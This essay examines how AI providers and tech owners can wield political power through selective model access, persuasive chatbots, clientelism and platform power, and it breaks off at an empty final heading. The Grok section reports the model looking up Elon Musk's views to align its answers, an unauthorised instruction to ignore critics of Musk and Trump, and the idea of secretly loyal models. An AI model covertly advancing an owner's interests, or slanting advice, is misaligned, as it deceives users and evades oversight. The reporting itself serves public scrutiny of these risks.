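The best-known case of a private supplier's discretion affecting a state is SpaceX's provision of satellite internet to Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Ukraine's digital minister appealed to Elon Musk on Twitter, and SpaceX switched on its Starlink service over Ukraine within hours. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to fly drones and direct artillery, and they had no equally good alternative.

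That September, Ukraine prepared to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones guided through Starlink. Walter Isaacson wrote in *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones then lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's. Musk later added that American sanctions barred him from serving Crimea without the government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president.

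A second episode is disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk ordered a shutdown in late September 2022 over areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was counter-attacking. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals lost their signal, and a Ukrainian attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were using, which is harder to defend than his refusal to extend service in the Crimean case.

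Musk's public remarks added to the uncertainty. In October 2022 he proposed a peace plan that would have left Crimea with Russia, and a Ukrainian ambassador crudely told him to get lost. After news broke that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine, Musk joked that he was following the ambassador's advice. A day later he said that SpaceX would keep paying. The joke may have meant nothing, but Ukraine couldn't safely assume so. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, was also careful with Musk. He told Ronan Farrow of the *New Yorker* that he felt he should treat Musk like a statesman because of his influence over the matter.

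By June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which put at least part of the supply on agreed terms. Ukraine still depended on Starlink, but less on Elon Musk's changing views of the war.

### Who gets the most capable models?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

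Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview, in some cases together with a cloud company. Customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, could use the model only if they were on an allow-list. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) said the two companies were giving priority to firms the internet relies on and to people who maintain widely used open-source software. This criterion is loose enough that thousands of organisations could claim to meet it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commentary site, noted that an organisation outside the scheme could not buy access whatever its budget or purpose, and said it was an open question whether Anthropic would publish its membership rules.

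The Mythos documentation, as quoted by WaveSpeedAI, described access as invitation-only with no self-serve sign-up, so a company that wasn't invited had no refusal to appeal. Lacking access could matter commercially as well as for security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, were launch partners, and a smaller competitor without the model might find it harder to win customers from them.

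Anthropic didn't have full control over access, however. A few months later the model's successor, Mythos 5, became unavailable because of American export controls, and Anthropic apologised to its customers. Access returned on 1 July 2026, according to Collab365's *Anthropic restores two models and adds controls for enterprise teams*. Updates in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that it returned for a set of American organisations after the US government approved. A foreign company that wanted the model therefore needed the goodwill of both Anthropic and the US government.

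OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking and cyber defence. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI chooses the testers and plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

### Credits and early access

Providers also give away use of their models. Glasswing's partners were to receive up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Particle News. AWS's Activate programme gives start-ups credits they can spend on models from Anthropic and others. It has offered up to $100,000 to start-ups that an approved investor or accelerator vouches for. Those that apply alone have been offered far less, so an approved investor can do a start-up a small favour by vouching for it.

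A gift of this kind can be an ordinary bargain if both sides write down what the giver gets in return. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Microsoft gave OpenAI cloud computing at a fraction of the usual cost. In exchange, OpenAI accepted demanding but clear terms, committing to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and giving up a share of its future revenue.

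Outside evaluators are in a more delicate position, because their job is to find fault with the company that gives them access. METR takes no payment from AI companies for testing their models, but it uses free access and credits. In its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required that they review and approve the text, because METR had seen confidential information. METR said that this was not true of its other reports. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that company-run access programmes are a poor substitute for independent research, partly because the company chooses the researchers. It proposes that companies promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith, and let an independent body decide who qualifies.

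### The case for letting providers choose

Mythos Preview provides the best argument for selective release. By Anthropic's account, it found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could build working attacks with little human help. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic called the model "strikingly capable" at this work. The same skill can help maintainers fix flaws and criminals exploit them. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone on the same day, attackers could have begun at once, while repairs to software on millions of machines take weeks or months. To give defenders a head start, someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

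The same argument justifies some of the practices that make selection look like patronage. A provider needs to be able to cut off a customer quickly if that customer turns out to be an attacker. It may have good reason to keep some recipients' names secret, since thieves might target anyone known to have the model. Publishing detailed criteria would also help impostors pose as eligible customers.

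Suppliers of ordinary goods are also largely free to choose their customers. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a manufacturer may decide whom to deal with, so long as it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. Few people would want to make a company sell to a buyer who had broken a contract with it. A provider that could never drop a customer would also be slower to take on risky or unknown ones, which would hurt newcomers most.

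These arguments support choosing by risk, but not without explanation or review, because a provider can privately tell a rejected hospital why it failed and let someone else check the decision. The arguments are also weaker for Windsurf than for Mythos, because Anthropic never claimed that Windsurf's programmers were dangerous and kept serving them through their own accounts.

### When does selection become patronage?

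*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) proposes four conditions under which a company's private decisions most threaten people's rights: the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Cursor faced the first condition but hardly the second, since most of its traffic already went to other models. Ukraine's army came close to facing all four in 2022.

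A customer who meets Marciniak's conditions is vulnerable, but becomes a client only by giving the provider something beyond the price. Secrecy and revocability make this exchange more likely but don't prove it, since many ordinary contracts are confidential and end at a month's notice. When access is both secret and revocable, though, the provider can reward or punish a customer for reasons that outsiders can't see, and the customer knows this.

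The public record contains little evidence that AI providers expect such favours. Windsurf warned publicly that Anthropic's conduct would harm the industry, but it didn't allege that Anthropic had asked for anything. Windsurf regained access six weeks later, so its criticism evidently didn't bar it permanently. OpenAI's known demand of SpaceX concerned the use of OpenAI's own models, a normal subject for a contract. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its competitors Google and Microsoft. It gained prestige from a list of famous partners, but some of them, such as Amazon and Google, supply it with computing power and money, so they are hardly its clients.

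OpenAI's approval of METR's text is the closest thing to a favour in these cases, and METR disclosed it. Kahl's deference to Musk suggests a subtler danger, because by his own account he adjusted his manner without being asked. Favours like that leave no written demand to find. One way to detect them would be to compare the provider's critics with equally qualified organisations that hadn't criticised it, and see whether the critics waited longer for access or lost it more often. But only the provider has records of whom it considered and turned down, and even those would miss the firms that kept quiet to keep their access.

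## How far can a company steer people through the AI that advises them?

A customer who loses access to a model notices at once, but someone who gets slightly slanted advice may never notice.

A company could steer people through its assistant in small steps. Someone asks the assistant about recipes and tax forms, gets good answers and stops checking them. Later they ask which plan for the local schools makes sense, or which candidate shares their values. The company trains the assistant and writes the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, so the company can make one option sound a little better or leave another out. Most people would make the same decision anyway, but a single change reaches everyone who asks.

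Lennart Luettgau and colleagues surveyed British adults around the 2024 general election and found that about 13 per cent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Suppose the same share do so in an invented country with 10 million voters, and 40 per cent of them use the same provider. That provider advises 520,000 voters. If a slant in its answers changes the vote of one in fifty, 10,400 people switch sides, and the gap between two candidates moves by 20,800 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. This would decide only a very close election, but one in fifty is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

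It is also unclear how many people check what an assistant tells them. According to an opinion piece in The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims, citing Anthropic's research about its own users, that consumers accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because someone who checks an answer in a search engine leaves no trace in the chat. But people do follow bad advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, volunteers sorted simulated medical images with help from an AI system that made noticeable mistakes. Many copied the mistakes and kept making them after they stopped using the system.

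### Where a slant comes from

Sometimes a company's owner wants its AI's answers to be slanted. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, report that Grok's tone changed quickly afterwards. They also write that, of the ways to make such changes, filtering the text a model learns from has the deepest effect but is very expensive, while rewriting its hidden instructions is cheap and easy but more superficial.

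A slant can also arise without anyone choosing it for political effect, because models learn from text and then from people's ratings of their answers. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), 935 registered American voters each exchanged five messages with one of three models about the coming election, when Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate. Nobody instructed the models to persuade, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers compared the same people before and after the conversations, so some of the change may come from time spent thinking about the election.

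Governments can press companies to adopt a slant as well. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the regulator requires providers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Even Western models have withheld information when people asked in simplified Chinese, because Chinese censorship had shaped much of the Chinese text the models were trained on.

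American pressure is less direct. In July 2025 President Donald Trump barred federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of "ideological neutrality". A year later the FTC proposed a policy under which steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" might count as deceiving consumers. The New Republic, which is hostile to the administration, argues that the vagueness is deliberate, since companies will comply too much rather than find out what the standard means. But a rule against hidden steering could also protect users if an independent body applied it evenly.

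All three kinds of slant may have the same effect on the user, but they give power to different people. When a government dictates the slant, the government gets most of the power. A slant that nobody chose does not help a company get its way until someone there notices it is useful and decides to keep it.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They typically moved about 9 points further towards the model's position than a control group did.

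Giving the models personal information so they could tailor arguments to each person, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point to their effect on average. Instructing them to use plenty of facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than telling them to be persuasive. Extra training could make them up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The most persuasive models also tended to be the least accurate. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage they tested would move people by 16 points, and that about 30 per cent of its factual claims would be wrong.

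The researchers found that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently. So a provider can make its model considerably more persuasive without making it bigger, and perhaps without meaning to. But the researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model choose its most convincing replies, so the leading companies are not the only ones that can build persuasive models.

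Hause Lin and colleagues tested a harder task, changing which candidate people preferred. Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained a month later. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, where voters had heard less about the candidates, the researchers measured shifts of around 10 points among people who opposed the candidate the model argued for.

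A 3-point shift doesn't mean that 3 per cent of people changed their vote. Someone who goes from 95 to 92 in favour of Trump will still vote for him. A referee made this point in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The first three experiments covered British political issues, and some of the partners were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them, and the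 best performers could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

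Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

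In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month, so opinions seem to keep drifting back. A company that wanted a lasting effect would probably have to keep repeating its message. An assistant that someone consults every day gives it the opportunity,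 but nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people stop responding.

### Assistants that suggest the words

In most of these experiments, the AI argued openly, but an assistant that completes people's sentences can influence them without appearing to argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side were twice as likely as people writing alone to write a paragraph that agreed with it, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's side.

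Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues repeated the test with 2,582 people and a wider range of topics in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, yet their attitudes moved towards the assistant's. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The biased suggestions also changed people's attitudes more than reading a ready-made argument did, perhaps because people tend to believe what they have written themselves.

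Participants in the *Reactive Writers* study (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Someone who judges every suggestion carefully can still end up with a one-sided essay, because nothing prompts them to think of the missing arguments.

People may also let an assistant speak for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and a model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and usually slightly. Some were no doubt satisfied with it, and others may have wanted to finish a paid survey. If people write to their representatives in the same way, a slant in the model could affect what politicians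 think voters want, even if no voter changes their mind.

### Owners with political aims

Experiments with chatbots have lasted months at most, so the best evidence on long exposure comes from television. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels spread across Italy in the early 1980s and reached some towns several years before others, partly because of where transmitters stood. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared these towns in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019) and found that those that received the channels before 1985 gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote when he first stood for office in 1994. The difference lasted through five elections.

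In those early years the channels showed films, soap operas and game shows, and almost no news. The researchers suggest that older viewers grew attached to the channels and kept watching when they later added news that favoured Berlusconi. People who had watched as children did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults, and may have been more receptive to his simple language. Berlusconi probably wasn't planning a political career when he bought the game shows, but he already had an audience when he entered politics. Still, an effect of one point after a decade of heavy viewing is small, which is a reason to doubt that a chatbot could remake a country's politics in a few months.

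An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, measured a faster effect. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to see either posts chosen by X's algorithm or the latest posts from accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification didn't change.

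Turning the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. While it was on, people had started following conservative activists it showed them, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts afterwards. An assistant's stored memory of a user might preserve an old slant in a similar way, but nobody has tested this.

Musk owned X by then, but we can't tell from the experiment whether he wanted this result. Researchers at Twitter had already found in 2021 that its algorithm boosted right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries they studied. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets a reaction may favour one side without anyone intending it.

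### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering some contested questions. According to The New Republic, TechCrunch asked Grok about immigration and saw "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration" in the notes it displays as it works. The programmer Simon Willison got a similar result when he asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He found nothing in Grok's hidden instructions telling it to do this, and guessed that the model had identified Musk as its owner and inferred that his opinion mattered.

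xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It said that, when someone asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI changed the instructions to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

This explanation is plausible, but xAI had already had trouble with Grok's instructions. In February 2025 they included a line to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI blamed on an employee who acted without permission. In May Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. It then promised to publish the instructions and review changes to them more strictly. Even if these explanations are all true, a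 single employee could alter what millions of people read about the company's owner.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty as a model's tendency to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without users, operators or auditors knowing. Anyone who opened Grok's notes could see its searches, so they were at most a poorly hidden loyalty. A later section considers whether someone could use a secretly loyal model to help seize power.

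### Advice to voters and officials

By 2026, American voters were asking chatbots about their ballots. *The New Republic* describes several cases first reported by *The New York Times*. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, uploaded a ballot with 61 candidates for governor to Claude, asked which ones fitted his values and narrowed the choice to two Democrats. He finished the whole ballot in half an hour. A man in Baltimore spent an hour on his, compared with about twenty hours at the previous election. A woman in Los Angeles County asked Claude whom to vote for.

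Voters are probably easiest to influence when they know least, and hardly anyone can know much about 61 candidates. An assistant that leaves one of them off a shortlist doesn't have to overcome any loyalty to that candidate. The experiments on Harris and Trump may therefore understate how much a biased assistant could influence voters in a local or primary election, where many have no firm view.

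But voters without an assistant have imperfect information too, and may rely on party leaflets or skip most of the ballot. Luettgau and colleagues also found in experiments that people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used an ordinary internet search.

Government officials ask AI for advice too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and its French rival Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Kyle was responsible for AI policy, so ChatGPT's maker had an interest in what he decided, though nothing suggests that either man got slanted answers.

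In the invented country, the company had to change 10,400 votes to shift an election by 0.2 points, but it might need to influence only one minister to change a rule. Unlike most voters, though, ministers have civil servants, rivals and journalists who check their reasoning. An official loses much of that protection if they read only an assistant's summary of a long consultation and nobody else reads the original.

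### Why real effects may be smaller

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and gave the AI their attention for up to 15 minutes. Outside a survey, most people avoid long political arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) directly compared a chatbot with campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds among 5,267 people and found them equally persuasive. This is a fairer test than comparing Lin's results with adverts from earlier elections, although it covered only three issues. The advert may well win more votes, because a campaign can show it to people who would never talk to its chatbot.

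A provider has less trouble getting attention, because its users already come to it with questions. But it would have to be subtle, because an assistant that answered a question about schools with 37 claims in favour of one party would soon attract complaints. A gentler slant would presumably change fewer minds. The experiments on writing assistants are closer to this situation than the debates, but they too measured attitudes soon after a single task.

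Competition offers some protection, because journalists and researchers can compare thousands of answers from rival assistants. But comparing answers doesn't help much when most assistants share a slant. Researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate models' answers to political questions, and the raters, including Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. They rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning among the eight companies, so even an owner who openly wants a different slant may struggle to produce it.

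A company also risks losing its users' trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, illustrated with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of the other party's leaders. Those who read it argued back more, and ChatGPT changed their minds 28 per cent less than it did in the control group. They also trusted AI less afterwards and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions. However, ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect, even though the warning was designed to be as strong as possible.

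Exposure didn't deter the US government, which agreed to buy xAI's Grok at the lowest price in its AI purchasing programme within months of Grok praising Hitler for much of a day in July 2025. Outsiders had caught Grok because its notes and answers were so blatant. An assistant that quietly omits one candidate from a list of 61 would be much harder to catch, because each voter sees only their own list and may never have heard of the missing candidate.

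## Can a provider turn its users into political supporters?

A company can win political support without changing anyone's opinions. Plunkitt won votes for Tammany Hall by finding jobs or rooms for people who may have had no view on its policies. The ride-hailing company Uber has got customers to lobby for it by telling them how a new law would affect their rides. Plunkitt's method, clientelism, works under different conditions from Uber's, which is an example of platform power.

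### How can a party buy a vote it can't see?

A voter who takes food from a party can still vote for its opponent, and a party that promises food after the election can withhold it. *Perverse Accountability* (Stokes 2005) treats this as a prisoners' dilemma. Both sides would gain if both kept the bargain, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so the trade would never take place if there were only one election.

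Repeated elections make it possible for a party to trade food for votes, because it can cut off anyone who takes the food and votes the other way. An organiser for Argentina's Peronist party told Stokes's team how she treated such a person: "He's dead. He died, forever." But the threat works only if the party has some chance of finding out how people voted. Stokes calls this monitoring and punishment of voters "perverse accountability", because in a healthy democracy voters find out what politicians have done and punish them for it.

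In her model, someone who prefers the other party will sell their vote if

C ≤ λb, where λ = pβ / (1 − β + pβ)

Here C is how much the person dislikes voting for the party, b is what the gift is worth to them, and p is the chance that the party detects a broken promise. The term β, between 0 and 1, is how much the person values a benefit at the next election compared with the same benefit now. Suppose the gift is worth 30 and β is 0.8. If the party catches half of those who break their promise, λ is two-thirds, so the gift can overcome a reluctance of up to 20. If it catches one in ten, the limit is just under 9. If it catches no one, it can buy votes only from people who don't mind which party they vote for.

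Parties improve their chances of finding out how someone voted by using brokers, local activists who live among the voters and know their jobs, families and opinions. Argentine parties printed their own ballot papers, so a Peronist broker could hand someone a Peronist paper in the taxi to the polling station and stay with them until they reached the booth. When Stokes's team surveyed 2,000 Argentines in 2003, 37 per cent believed that party workers could find out how a neighbour had voted, although the ballot was officially secret. Even if that belief is wrong, it is enough to make a threat to punish people for how they vote work.

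An earlier survey of 1,920 voters in three provinces gives a rough idea of how many votes such gifts win. About 12 per cent of low-income respondents said a party had given them something during the 2001 campaign, usually food. Around a fifth of these, or 2 to 3 per cent of all low-income respondents, said it had influenced their vote. The true figure is probably higher, because people are embarrassed to admit it. Only 7 per cent of the whole sample said they had received anything, but 44 per cent said parties gave things out in their neighbourhood. Gifts were more common in small towns, where brokers know everyone, and among people who had voted with a ballot paper from a party worker.

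The model also implies that a party shouldn't give food to loyal supporters, who will vote for it anyway. Yet Peronist sympathisers in Stokes's own survey were more likely than other people to receive gifts, and her later book with colleagues found that parties in several countries favour their supporters. A likely reason is that, besides buying votes, parties pay people to turn out or to stay at home, as Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014) describe in *Varieties of Clientelism*. Turnout is much easier to check than a vote, because anyone outside the polling station can see who goes in.

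### What the secret ballot did in Chile

A government can lower p by making the ballot harder to observe. Before 1958 each Chilean party printed its own ballot papers, and voters had to ask for the one they wanted. Landowners taught their workers to sign their names so that the workers could register, then went with them to vote. Many were *inquilinos*, permanent labourers who lived on the estate and had good reason to fear eviction, since the alternatives, such as migrant labour, were usually worse.

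*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) explains why landowners could get these votes so cheaply. A landowner can't watch every worker all day, so he makes the job good enough that workers don't want to lose it. The threat of dismissal then keeps them working, and he can also use it to control their votes at little extra cost. A party could therefore buy votes more cheaply from one landowner than from his workers one by one.

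In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. They expected the landowners' parties, the Conservatives and Liberals, to lose most where *inquilinos* were most numerous relative to registered voters.

| Average right-wing share of the vote, per cent | 1957 | 1965 | Fall in points |
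|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities with fewer *inquilinos* | 32.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Municipalities with more *inquilinos* | 49.1 | 18.8 | 30.3 |

The gap between the two groups shrank from 17 points to 3. In the main statistical model, which controls for lasting differences between municipalities, an extra 14 *inquilinos* per 100 voters was associated with about 6 more points for the right in 1957 and almost no difference in 1965.

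The secret ballot may be only part of the explanation. The right lost support all over Chile in these years, and it had more to lose where it had started stronger. In municipalities with few *inquilinos*, its share of the vote fell by half. If its share had also halved in the other municipalities, it would have ended at about 24 per cent there, leaving only the further fall of 5 or 6 points to attribute to the ballot. The estimates also weaken when Baland and Robinson let each province follow its own trend. On the other hand, in about half of their models the link with *inquilinos* fades by 1961, before most of the right's national decline.

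Land prices provide separate evidence. They fell by about 26 per cent after the reform in areas where patron-client ties predominated, according to a summary of a follow-up study by Baland and Robinson that Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*. Buyers had apparently been paying for control of the workers' votes as well as for the land.

### When the boss asks

A secret ballot hides how people vote, but as Baland and Robinson point out, an employer can still see who joins a union or a demonstration. In 2012 an Ohio coal mine required its workers to attend a rally for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, without pay. Some miners said they feared losing their jobs if they stayed away. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, many private employers in the United States may legally dismiss workers who refuse to take part in politics, according to Hertel-Fernandez (2016), in *How Employers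 Recruit Their Workers into Politics*.

The Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics* summarises a telephone survey of more than 1,000 American employees. A quarter said their boss had tried to engage them in politics. Much of this was harmless, such as reminders to register to vote, and most of those contacted didn't feel intimidated. But about 7 per cent of all respondents reported messages that made them uncomfortable or threatened closures, layoffs or shorter hours. That is only about 70 people, and given the margin of error, the national figure could be anywhere from 3 to 10 per cent.

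Employers' requests seem to increase employees' political participation. In *American Employers as Political Machines*, Hertel-Fernandez (2017) found that employees were much more likely to report taking part in politics around the 2014 election if their employer had asked them to. Employers' requests were about as effective as those from unions and parties, and most effective when they came with warnings of job losses. However, the findings rely on employees' own reports, and bosses may choose to approach employees already interested in politics.

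The secret ballot doesn't protect workers from a boss who warns that the plant will close if the wrong candidate wins. He doesn't need to know how anyone voted, because if the plant closes, everyone loses their job however they voted. The warning works on anyone who believes it, and a company can use the same warning on its customers.

### Platform power

Some companies may not need to issue the warning. Culpepper and Thelen argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that politicians hesitate to regulate companies such as Amazon and Google because they expect voters to punish anyone who interferes with next-day deliveries or free searches. The paper calls this influence "platform power".

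Political scientists already recognised two other sources of business power. Companies have instrumental power when they lobby and donate, and structural power when governments fear that they will invest elsewhere. Platform power resembles structural power because officials hold back without anyone asking them to, but the officials fear losing votes rather than investment and jobs. Google, for example, employs few people for a company of its size, and nobody expects it to stop investing in its search engine because of a new law.

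Culpepper and Thelen think a platform can draw political power from its users when they both appreciate it and rely on it every day. A large market share isn't enough. People depend on their electricity supplier, but they don't love it and want the state to check its prices. They may love Lego, but they could manage without it. The users also have to vote in the places that regulate the platform. Airbnb's customers mostly live outside the cities they visit, which helps explain why mayors have restricted it more than Uber.

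Culpepper and Thelen predict that platform power will fail when an issue sets users against the company or when it leads them to think as citizens rather than consumers. In 2018, the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data set users against the company, and California soon passed a strict privacy law with support from both parties.

Denmark is their example of people thinking as citizens. Danish unions ran a campaign arguing that Uber's drivers were avoiding the taxes that pay for the welfare state. Its videos, starring a well-known comic actor, got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017, after a new taxi law. In an interview with Good Authority, Thelen said that such companies find it harder to win over consumers where unions are strong, partly because many of those consumers are union members.

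The theory can explain almost any result after the event, because one can always say that users were thinking as consumers if the platform won and as citizens if it lost. It is more informative to compare campaigns in which a company used the same tactic and got different results.

### Uber in New York and TikTok in Washington

In July 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill that would have limited Uber's growth in New York to about 1 per cent while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed users no cars or a wait of 25 minutes and let them email the mayor and council. Within a week, the city had dropped the cap and kept only the study. The effect of the app campaign is hard to separate from that of Uber's heavy spending on television adverts and the support of the state's governor.

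Three years later the city did freeze new licences, even though Uber had many more riders than before and again urged them to object. This suggests that Uber's power didn't depend only on how many people relied on it. By then several taxi and hire-car drivers had killed themselves, some of them deep in debt, and the council was now debating drivers' pay and congestion as well as waiting times. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's prediction, since New Yorkers had new reasons to think as citizens.

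TikTok made a similar appeal in March 2024. Congress was considering a bill that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, and a message in the app urged them to call their representatives. Congressional offices received a flood of calls, many from teenagers. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that same day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 six days later. Members had worried that China could use TikTok to influence Americans, and some took the calls as proof.

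But TikTok's popularity mattered later. According to the Pew Research Center, support for a ban among American adults fell from 50 per cent in March 2023 to 32 per cent in the summer of 2024. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, repeatedly postponed enforcing the law after it took effect in January 2025. He said that the app had helped him with young voters. Enforcing the law would have taken the app away from its users immediately, which Congress's vote in 2024 had not done. In January 2026, a new joint venture took over the American business, and ByteDance kept a minority stake.

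### Could an AI provider have clients?

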